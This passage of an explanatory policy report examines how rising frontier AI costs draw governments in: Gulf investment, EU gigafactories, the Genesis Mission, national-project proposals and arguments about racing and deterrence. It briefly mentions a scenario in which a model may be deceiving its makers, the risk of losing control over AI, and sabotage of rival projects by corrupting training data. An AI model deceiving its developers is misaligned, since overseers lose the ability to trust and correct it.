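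Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts Humain's planned investment at more than $100 billion for 2.2 gigawatts of data centers, or about $45 billion a gigawatt, somewhat above Epoch AI's typical figure of $38 billion. Humain also invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought the company. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly spent about $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has agreed with the United States on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's typical figure.

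American developers have wanted this money. In July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff, in a message that WIRED published, that more than $100 billion was available in the Middle East and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He wanted investors from the region on purely financial terms. Anthropic had earlier ruled out Saudi funding, and the message is some of the most direct evidence that the cost of frontier AI leads private companies to seek money from states. Anthropic's stock-market listing has since given it another large source of money. OpenAI still relies more on the Gulf, and investors from the Emirates were leading its funding round in November 2026.

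Gulf state money has helped American companies compete with one another, but it has not turned their commercial race into a state-led one. Gulf funds bought minority stakes, which don't let them set the pace of training. The United States held most of the political control. In return for access to American chips, the Emirates accepted export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. The Emirates have also built their own models, the open-weight Falcon series, but no Gulf developer was among the leaders in 2026.

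This investment also makes it harder to separate private from public money. A forecast of when training costs will outgrow private investment should not count sovereign fund money as private. Costs might exceed the available funding sooner if the Gulf funds withdrew, while more investment from them could let the commercial race continue at costs that ordinary investors would refuse.

### Europe's gigafactories

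The European Union has tried to build computing capacity that its own companies are not building. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan for AI gigafactories, data centers with more than 100,000 AI processors each that companies, researchers and public bodies could use to train and run models. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, opened the bidding for up to seven of them in July 2026. Public bodies are to provide up to €10 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), and private investors at least another €20 billion.

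The EU and 18 member states will help pay for AI gigafactories by buying computing time in advance. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) describes them as anchor customers, whose early commitment lowers the risk for private investors. EU funding per site is capped at €500 million in one category of bids and €1 billion in the other, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The chips will still be American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get them.

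Much of the public money is not yet committed. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026) reported that the EU had committed only about €1 billion. The other €4 billion of the EU's share depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have yet to agree on, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The second phase of each site, which is supposed to multiply its computing capacity by 2.5 to 3, therefore has no firm funding. The Commission had at first planned to invest €20 billion, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*.

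The subsidy is also smaller than it looks. The Commission says that public money will cover 34% of a project's cost, but according to Fakti it applies only to the AI chips. If chips and related equipment make up 70% of the cost of a site, as Brookfield plans in Kentucky, the public share of the whole is

34% × 70% ≈ 24%,

and operators have to pay for staff and electricity on top. European industrial electricity costs about twice as much as American.

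Prospective bidders worry even more about finding customers. Few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models, and industry experts told Fakti's source that about 70% of current demand is for running models. But the rules require each site to split its capacity equally between training and running models. A shortage of developers limits demand for compute, so governments cannot fix Europe's position by subsidising chips alone.

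EuroHPC set the bidding deadline for 12 November 2026 and has since postponed it more than once. El Derecho gives 30 December as the new date for the category in which Spain is bidding, while Lupa.cz reported 4 February 2027. The EU expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and they must start operating within 18 months. The first sites would therefore open around the second half of 2028, more than three years after the announcement. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion by then. Split equally seven ways, €30 billion comes to about $4.9 billion per share.

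### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Other middle powers have bought public compute mostly for research and domestic industry. In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It plans to expand its public research compute twentyfold by 2030. Colossus 2 has about 550,000 accelerators, a hundred times as many as Isambard-AI.

South Korea has gone further towards backing developers. In 2025 it budgeted about 1.46 trillion won to buy 13,000 advanced chips and chose five teams to compete for public compute and data, with the weakest eliminated at intervals. The goal was a domestic model that performed at least 95% as well as the leading foreign ones, which would allow it to be slightly behind the frontier. Later that year the government and four large Korean companies planned to acquire 260,000 Nvidia chips, about 50,000 of them for public use.

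Japan pledged in 2024 to provide more than 10 trillion yen (then about $65 billion) in public support for AI and chips by 2030. Much of this supports chip manufacturing, including by the new company Rapidus. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a sovereign AI index in which Japan and the Emirates account for over two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed.

The table compares some of these programmes with the $38 billion cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center. The programmes fund different things over different periods, so the percentages only indicate scale.

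| Programme | Approximate cost | Share of a one-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | $0.3 billion | 1% |
| South Korea's 2025 chip purchase | $1 billion | 3% |
| State money in DeepSeek's two rounds | $4.4 billion | 12% |
| EU gigafactories, public money | $11.4 billion | 30% |
| EU gigafactories, public and private money | $34 billion | 90% |
| Humain's data center plan | over $100 billion | over 260% |

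All seven European sites together would thus cost less than one large American site.

### Proposals to share the cost

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, published in August 2026, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. A state has to pay that cost again for each new generation of chips, and it also needs experienced researchers.

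Falling costs would help a state follow the leaders, as they help private followers. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability about every eight months, so after two years the same ability takes about one-eighth as much. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 might cost a few million in 2026. In Woodward and Rogoyski's view, a determined state can therefore always build last year's model, but most would do better to run existing open-weight models on their own computers. They estimate that this would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, and that adapting a model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. Their paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed and takes many of its figures from other reports, but these costs help explain why most governments have aimed below the frontier.

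Abecassis and colleagues agree that a mid-sized country cannot reach the frontier alone, but think a group could, because training a model costs the same however many countries use it. If ten countries equally split the cost of the $20.6 billion cluster projected for 2028, each would pay about $2.1 billion. They would also pool researchers and data, and keep access that no foreign government could cut off. The blueprint cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

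The blueprint's cost projections already look low. It put the leading 2026 cluster at $5.7 billion, whereas Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic cost $35 billion to build. That figure includes buildings and power equipment, and Anthropic does not use the whole site for one training run, but the difference is very large. Members would also have to pay for experiments. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year on compute for research, training and internal use, roughly eight times CERN's annual budget. Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less, and that a partnership could bet on new methods instead of matching the leaders' scale.

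Other assumptions in the blueprint are weaker. It expected five European gigafactories to be delivering more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the EU had not chosen any sites by November 2026. The blueprint also cites a count that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for American companies, so it is the number a partnership could try to attract, not the number it has.

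Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, written in 2024 and published online in 2025, instead proposes that the United States lead a partnership of allies and companies. He expected the cost of a cluster to grow about tenfold with each generation of models and to pass $100 billion by the seventh generation. The largest companies might be able to afford that, but only by "betting the company", and a trillion-dollar cluster would probably need a state's backing. If several governments borrowed for the project, they would share the debt. Companies would contribute because they already expect profits, while buying them outright would cost trillions.

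Under Belfield's plan, the partners would start with one pilot cluster, ordered a chip generation ahead. If it worked, they would build larger ones and eventually bring in private projects by selling the newest chips to the partnership first. Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven criteria, including safety, legitimacy and security. The allied project came first on five and last on feasibility.

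The United States has less reason to share costs than it did when Belfield wrote. He compared the coming clusters with the largest corporate projects of the time, at $20 billion to $50 billion, but the four hyperscalers planned to spend an average of about $180 billion each in 2026. Washington currently has little need for its allies' money, but it needs their factories, because companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make most of the advanced chips, or the memory and manufacturing equipment they require. Allies could bargain with that supply, as Belfield notes, though several depend on American military protection.

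### Where high costs bring states in

High costs have drawn states into AI most clearly where the state had spare capital or a strong developer to back. The Gulf states had spare capital, and China had both. Where private capital is thin and the state has neither advantage, high costs seem to have discouraged governments from aiming for the frontier. The EU halved its planned public contribution while the price of a leading cluster was rising, and South Korea set its target below the leaders.

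State money has also produced less progress at the frontier than the amounts spent would lead one to expect. In May 2026, before most of the Chinese state's investment in DeepSeek, models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within ten points of the best model on Epoch AI's index, and private money had paid for much of these companies' work. Public spending on chips, data centers and electricity may have helped them more than state shareholdings did. The Gulf states have reached the frontier only as part-owners of American companies.

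In these cases, only the rise in the state's share of DeepSeek's funding from 2% to 27% supports the forecast of a state-backed race, and the support is modest. The rise could be the start of a trend or the result of one popular investment. DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai, which City News Service expects in early 2027, should help show which it is. If ordinary investors supply most of the next round, DeepSeek will have followed Anthropic's path to the stock market, with the state owning somewhat more of its shares.

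## National AI projects and what they would cost

In a national AI project, a state would both pay to train frontier models and decide what to train and how fast. State investors put billions into DeepSeek without gaining a vote, and the US government restricted Anthropic's models without paying for them, so neither case qualifies. As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have started a national project, although American officials often compare their AI plans to the Manhattan Project.

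### Payment, direction and secrecy

A national project can be open or secret. The US government funded and directed the Manhattan Project and hid it from most of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* describes how, in 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque for a project they knew almost nothing about. The government also funded and directed the Apollo programme, but announced its goal to the world.

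An AI project that took the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would cost about $122 billion a year today, roughly what the United States spends on all its intelligence agencies. Spending on that scale would be hard to hide, and so would the data centers, which would be visible from the air. Officials could more easily hide what a known data center was training.

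Computer scientist Nicholas Carlini's forecasting question, *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, requires a single national project, as distinct from ordinary research funding. A government that nationalized a laboratory worth over $10 billion or forced several smaller ones to merge would qualify, but a science agency that shared out $10 billion among academics would not.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

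Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the best-known forecast of an American national AI project in June 2024. In "The Project", a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as good as humans at all mental work. He expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. He also expected Congress to supply trillions of dollars and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than literal nationalization.

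Cost plays a small part in Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for a government AI project. He thought that private companies could not keep their models from Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon, and that competing companies would neglect safety. He considered the need for security almost enough by itself to justify the project. Money matters more in the "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he suggested that a trillion-dollar cluster might require a national consortium.

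*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds it plausible that AI will reach this level and become essential to military competition, but disputes that the government would therefore take over. That step is doubtful because the United States already relies on private companies for fighter aircraft and satellites, and the National Security Agency reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 without running Anthropic. If the government can get the models it wants by contract, it has less reason to merge their developers.

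*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also bases its argument mainly on espionage, claiming that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Government control would not necessarily solve this problem, since Soviet agents, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the bomb to Moscow from inside the Manhattan Project. Merging the developers into one laboratory would also put all their secrets within reach of a single well-placed spy.

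### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on the security effects of trade with China, asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) proposed multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The commission also wanted the project to have a DX rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Suppliers must fill DX orders before others.

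The Commission did not say how much its plan would cost. The state would pay companies to do the work, so its control would depend on how officials wrote the contracts. Two years later, Congress had not created the programme.

### Government control in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a government that gradually gains control of a company it doesn't need to fund. In late 2026 the Pentagon begins to contract directly with the leading American developer, the fictional OpenBrain. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. Some officials want to nationalize the company, but the president only adds military and intelligence staff to its security team. In October 2027, after a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be deceiving its makers, the White House sets up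 an oversight committee of officials and company managers.

In the AI 2027 scenario, state control comes sooner in China. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership brings the country's AI researchers into a collective led by its strongest developer and starts concentrating new chips at one huge site beside a nuclear power plant. China then has a national project, while OpenBrain's investors and customers keep paying for the American effort. The paper presents the scenario as one plausible path and does not claim that every event would happen on its date.

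### The predictions at the end of 2026

The table grades the dated predictions of Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* against what had happened by early December 2026.

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: a one-gigawatt training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars | 2026 | Right. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion |
| Aschenbrenner: about $500 billion of AI investment in a year | 2026 | Probably too low. Four hyperscalers planned $725 billion, though not all of it for AI |
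| Aschenbrenner: AI revenue of $100 billion a year at a company such as Google or Microsoft | about mid-2026 | Apparently late |
| Aschenbrenner: a US government AGI project under way | late 2026 to 2028 | Not started, still open |
| Aschenbrenner: a ten-gigawatt cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars | 2028 | Not due, but Microsoft's Fairwater site should have only about 2.3 gigawatts that year |
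| *AI 2027*: Pentagon contracts directly with the leading developer | late 2026 | Right, but it happened in June 2025 |
| *AI 2027*: China centralises its AI research | mid-2026 | No public sign of it |
| *AI 2027*: joint government and company oversight of the leading developer | October 2027 | Not due |

The revenue result relies on *How did Leo do?* (2026), for which Claude checked Aschenbrenner's claims in March 2026. It put the top company's revenue at about $60 billion. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October, so Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction may come true within months of the date he gave.

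Both forecasts did better on what companies would spend and sell than on what governments would do. Aschenbrenner's figures for the cluster, made two and a half years ahead, were in the right range, but the government response he predicted had not come by the time companies spent the money. He allowed for this by comparing the situation to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Washington did little in the early weeks and then acted all at once. Because he predicted sudden action, his forecast is hard to judge before its final date.

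### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025, is the programme that most resembles a national project in name. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It puts the Department of Energy in charge of a shared platform that joins federal scientific data with the national laboratories' supercomputers. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to build agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The department says it aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

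The Genesis Mission order names no sum and depends on money that Congress appropriates. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). More than 15 agencies will contribute research grants, data and facilities, so some of this may be existing work under a new name. The Defense Department expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the next year (FedScoop, *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*, 2026).

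In October eleven companies pledged another $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* (2026). Six other companies promised the remaining $400 million. The pledges are for computing credits and tools instead of cash, and the White House has not said how it valued them or over what period the companies will provide them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*.

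These are small sums for the companies. Anthropic's $150 million would cover about a day and a half of its compute spending at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The developers are also subsidising the state's researchers, which is the reverse of the support forecast in a state-backed race.

The Genesis Mission is not a national project in the sense used here, mainly because it does not set out to build a frontier model. The government directs work on 33 scientific challenges, from the causes of chronic disease to the design of weapons components. According to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, a $293 million funding call had produced 278 team awards by the summer. The awards average about $1 million each if they use the whole sum. Another $159 million went to twelve larger projects in fields such as fusion, geothermal energy and enzyme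 design (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, 2026). Carlini's rule excludes a collection of grants like this one.

The order also gives the government no power over developers. The energy secretary can set priorities for his department's laboratories and computers, but he has to reach agreements with companies. Partners must follow rules on security and data access, but the order doesn't let officials decide what OpenAI or Anthropic trains for its own customers. The mission's launch, budget and most of its projects are public, though the weapons work will presumably be secret.

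A president could later use the platform to train a general model, since the order provides for computers capable of large-scale training. But $5 billion would pay for only about 13% of a typical one-gigawatt data center. Some of the administration's allies want the mission to focus more on science. In Townhall (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute urges Trump to use the mission to cure cancer. He also wants developers to promise to use at least 75% of their compute to serve customers rather than improve their own models.

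The Genesis Mission resembles the energy research that the United States funded after the 1973 oil crisis more than it resembles the Manhattan Project. The government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on that research over 35 years, and observers generally rate its results below those of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The Congressional Research Service, which compared the three, points out that the bomb and the Moon landing each had a single clear goal and the government as customer. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to succeed in a commercial market. The Genesis Mission has 33 challenges and many intended users. A project to build the most capable model possible would have a clearer goal, but it would enter a market that already has paying customers.

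### What the Manhattan and Apollo programmes cost

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946 ($22 billion in 2008 dollars), about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million. Apollo cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973 ($98 billion in 2008 dollars). The Congressional Research Service also puts each programme at 0.4% of national output in its peak year, a better basis for comparison because the economy has grown so much.

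Its other figures allow a check. A programme's share of output equals its share of federal spending multiplied by federal spending's share of output. Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending in 1966, when such spending was about 17% of output, so its share was

2.2% × 17% ≈ 0.37%.

The agency puts the Manhattan Project at 1% of federal spending in its peak year, which it gives as 1946. Federal spending was about a quarter of output that year, so the project's share of output would have been 0.25%. In 1945 federal spending was just over 40% of output, which gives 0.4%. So the agency's percentages seem to describe 1945, the war's last full year of spending, and 0.4% looks right for that year.

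Berg and Ho (2025) convert these shares into today's money in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI. They use 0.8% for the Apollo period because they count all of NASA, while the Congressional Research Service counts only the Moon programme. The table follows their conversion, which implies annual US output of about $30.5 trillion.

| Spending | Share of output | Equivalent today |
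|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo programme, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| All of NASA at the Apollo peak | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Four hyperscalers' planned capital expenditure, 2026 | 2.4% | $725 billion |
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments | 0.02% | $5 billion |

The hyperscalers' share is slightly too high, because output grew between 2025 and 2026. More importantly, part of the $725 billion pays for things other than AI, and some of it pays for data centers abroad. If 70% were for AI and 70% of that were spent in the United States, the amount would be

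$725 billion × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ $355 billion,

or about 1.2% of output, still three times the peak of either programme. American AI spending would fall below the Manhattan Project's share only if it made up less than 17% of the four companies' total. The total also leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and other companies that build data centers.

The programmes and the private spending differ in kind, since a single team built the bomb, while the hyperscalers compete with each other and use much of what they build to serve customers. But the average hyperscaler planned to spend $181 billion in 2026, more than the Manhattan Project's share would come to today.

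### The training run an Apollo-sized budget could buy

Berg and Ho assume a government project that spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on computing hardware. A dollar buys an Nvidia H100 chip's worth of 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second in the first year, and 30% more in each year after that. The chips run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their rated speed, and less precise numbers double the work they can do. The size of the run is then

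0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3<sup>2</sup>) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations.

That is about 240 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the project spent the Moon programme's 0.4% instead of NASA's 0.8%, the run would be half as large, or about 120 times Grok 4.

Berg and Ho also estimated how large the run could be without any new money, by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales to American buyers. On that trend, companies would be spending about $230 billion a year on hardware anyway. If the government pooled the resulting 27 million H100-equivalent chips, a 100-day run could reach 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. They settled on an estimate of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> by the end of 2027, which they considered about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the compute of separate developers, without building any faster, would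 make the largest project's share four or five times as big and bring progress forward by about a year.

Powering the chips at a single site would be difficult because they would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average and six or seven times as much as New Carlisle. Berg and Ho think the government could supply it from gas plants already planned, or by using emergency powers to requisition existing ones. They acknowledge that the preparatory experiments for large training runs take time regardless of funding, and that a war over Taiwan might prompt such a project but also cut off its chips. Their timetable assumed spending from 2025 to 2027, but no project had begun by the end of 2026. One that started now could meet that timetable only by taking chips that companies already own.

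### What a state would add

In 2026, companies are already spending more on AI than a government would with a budget the size of the Manhattan Project's. New public money would compete for the same chips and turbines, so in the short run it might raise their price more than their supply. A government could contribute more by concentrating the compute that is now divided among companies. Since private money is not lacking, it would need another motive to do this, such as security or a wish to set one pace for every developer.

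Taking over existing facilities would be expensive for taxpayers because the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it seizes private property. Three years at Berg and Ho's $244 billion a year would total $732 billion, about what the four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. Even the smaller Manhattan Project-sized budget of $122 billion a year would equal about 60% of what Congress now spends on all research and development. The government could instead pay for priority on the companies' machines, which would cost less but leave the companies as owners.

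The cost argument for a national project would become stronger if private investment collapsed. If the hyperscalers cut their spending by five-sixths, a Manhattan-sized programme would match what was left. War could also strengthen the argument, because a government at war can borrow far more than any company. Aschenbrenner notes that the United States borrowed over 60% of its output during the Second World War, equivalent to more than $17 trillion when he wrote.

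Even a trillion-dollar cluster in 2030 may not require public money. The four hyperscalers together would spend a trillion dollars in under seventeen months at the rate they plan for 2026. None of them could comfortably pay for such a cluster alone, but a consortium might, if the companies were willing to share it and antitrust officials let them.

China's government may already be spending nearly as large a share of national output on AI as the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Bank of America forecast up to $56 billion in Chinese government spending on AI infrastructure in 2025, about 0.3% of the country's output. Beijing could therefore create a national project largely by redirecting money it already spends, while Washington would have to find most of the money or take control of what private companies have built.

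## When a race among companies becomes a race among states

A government that pays for frontier development might still not control its pace or purpose. The forecast's last two premises are that state money will bring state control, and that developers under state control will race for state ends. The first of these does not hold as a general rule, since state money gave the state no votes at DeepSeek, and the state exerted control over Anthropic without funding it. Counting who has received public money is therefore a poor way to tell when a race among companies has become a race among states.

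### Four tests of whose race it is

**Who pays for the next model?** Only new money counts, so a gift of existing shares does not.

The Cairo Review essay treats control over when to train and release models as more important than ownership. The best evidence of who has that control is a dispute between a company and its government, because a power that nobody has used may not exist.

A company usually competes for customers and revenue, whereas a state may want to stay ahead of another state. Speeches are weak evidence of which goal is driving a company, since executives who want lighter regulation have a reason to talk about China. It is stronger evidence if a developer gives up profitable sales for a national goal, or builds something that only a military would buy.

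One way to find out which rival sets a company's pace is to imagine each rival stopping in turn. If Anthropic would slow down once OpenAI and Google did, whatever happened in China, its domestic competitors set its pace and the US government could slow them all. If it would carry on because of DeepSeek, the US and Chinese governments would have to agree on a slowdown.

The table applies the tests to five arrangements, of which the second and fifth do not yet exist at the frontier. The answers about winning and rivals are judgements.

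| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | What counts as winning | Rival that sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed American developer, such as Anthropic | shareholders and customers | managers, though officials can block access | revenue and the best model | other American developers |
| American developer with a 5% federal holding | shareholders and customers | managers | the same, plus a higher share price for the public fund | other American developers |
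| American developer that a Gulf fund helps to finance | partly a foreign state | managers, within American export rules | revenue for the company, returns and access to technology for the fund | other American developers |
| Chinese private developer under state guidance, such as DeepSeek | mostly private investors, with a growing state share | the founder, unless the state objects | better models, and less national dependence on foreign technology | domestic competitors and the American leaders |
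| Government-run laboratory | taxpayers | officials | whatever officials choose, probably a lead over a rival state | the rival state's developers |

The state is the answer to all four questions only for the government-run laboratory. With the Gulf fund, a state pays but the race stays commercial. A race could also serve a national purpose without state funding. Suppose officials asked a listed American developer to give the intelligence agencies first use of every model and to stay six months ahead of China, and the company agreed because the government could otherwise delay its releases. Customers and shareholders would still pay for the training, so a forecast based only on funding would miss the change.

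Parts of this combination already exist. The National Security Agency reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese networks, and President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But American developers still mostly compete for the same customers and researchers, and there is little sign that officials decide what the companies train.

The United States and China can also interpret the same arrangement between a company and a state differently, so each government could respond to a state project that the other has not started. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts regard the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit the state. American analysts often consider China's private developers nationalized in all but name.

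A state project needs a rival before it can race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work. If they are right, an American project to beat China might push China into racing.

### How a state project could make development more careful

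The simplest argument for a single national project is that it would face less pressure to cut corners because it would have no domestic competitor. This assumes that rivalry between companies in the same country causes much of the haste. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson question how much a merger would help. Regulation could slow several companies at once, and teams inside one project might still race each other. Competition also has some benefits, since developers look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible.

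A second argument concerns theft. If a rival can steal a model's parameters, the developer loses its lead and any time it hoped to spend on safety. A government could give one project its best protection. In 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation* reported that no developer met the third of RAND's five security levels, the level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Resisting a hostile state takes the fourth or fifth level.

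The argument assumes that the government could not protect several companies as well as a single project. Forethought sees no reason in principle why it couldn't, and points out that a single project would attract more determined spies. A merged project might not be a smaller target, because it would still have many buildings and employees. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that a large fraction of the leading researchers in an American compound would have to be Chinese nationals. A government that excluded them would lose much of the talent the project needed.

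The best argument for state involvement is that states can make agreements that companies cannot. Even if antitrust law let American developers slow down together, they could not make DeepSeek, a Chinese company, do the same. The American and Chinese governments could limit the largest training runs in both countries and inspect each other's data centers.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think such an agreement is more achievable than people assume. They treat the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does but would rather race if the other races. Their illustrative payoffs, shown here for the state choosing the row, are:

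| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Their printed table has the 0 and the 2 swapped. This is probably a mistake, because it would make holding back the better choice whatever the other state did, which contradicts their description.

Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if

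10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9.

A state would need to be only about 11% confident that its rival would not race, so inspections could be far from perfect. But this result depends on giving racing alone a value of 2. If leaders valued it at 9, they would need to be more than 50% confident. If they valued it above 10, they would race even against a rival they trusted completely. Katzke and Futerman give it a low value because they expect a lone winner to face war, loss of control over its AI, or the collapse of its own democracy. A president who doubted all three would value racing alone more highly.

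Inspectors would also have to tell a forbidden project from ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be fairly easy, because a project to build superintelligence would need huge, visible data centers, and states could keep military computing elsewhere. That is harder to believe after 2026, because a developer like Anthropic can move chips between research and customers, so a satellite picture of a large site shows little about how the site is being used.

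A state can sign an agreement on AI development without owning the developers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit private chemical plants, and governments are responsible for the companies on their territory. The ability to make binding agreements is therefore a good reason for states to regulate AI development but a much weaker reason to take it over.

### How it could make development more dangerous

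Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that the usual reason for a national project is also a reason against it. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. If that is true, and China knows it, China has good reason to stop the American project before it succeeds. It could use cyberattacks, or strike data centers and chip factories in the hope of keeping the war limited.

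They consider three reasons China might not attack a US project. China might not understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no reason to race it. The United States might hide its progress, but this is unlikely because the data centers are so large and use so much electricity. Or China might think it could win, which implies a close race with no time to spare for safety. The project would also speed up China's own work if China could steal the research, and give China more reason to attack if it couldn't.

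The argument that racing could provoke an attack is strongest against people who expect AI to bring a sudden military advantage. If AI improves armies gradually, other states can keep up and have less reason to attack, but there is also less reason to race. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. They reply that unjustified fear of a first strike could still make leaders quick to act in a crisis.

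It is less clear that the change from company to state projects would itself provoke an attack. China would have as much to fear from a superintelligence owned by Google as from one owned by a state. Hendrycks and colleagues describe corporate efforts as several "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way. But they argue that a national project in a desert compound, openly aiming for global dominance, would be both an easy target and an unmistakable threat. Several companies with customers in many countries look less threatening, and a rival would have to attack all of them.

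"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence instead of a race. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power would know that its rivals would sabotage any attempt it made to dominate AI, starting with hacking and corrupting training data. They think the threat would hold because nobody can cheaply protect a large data center. An underground site could take three to five times as long to build and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. If the delay were two years and compute for frontier models kept growing fivefold a year, a site planned for the largest training run at the time would be 25 times too small when it opened.

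An earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), warns that deterrence of this kind could itself lead to war. If developers became good at resisting hackers, the only credible threat left would be a missile attack. Deterrence would also be difficult in practice because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. A government might mistake a software bug for sabotage, or miss real sabotage and go on racing.

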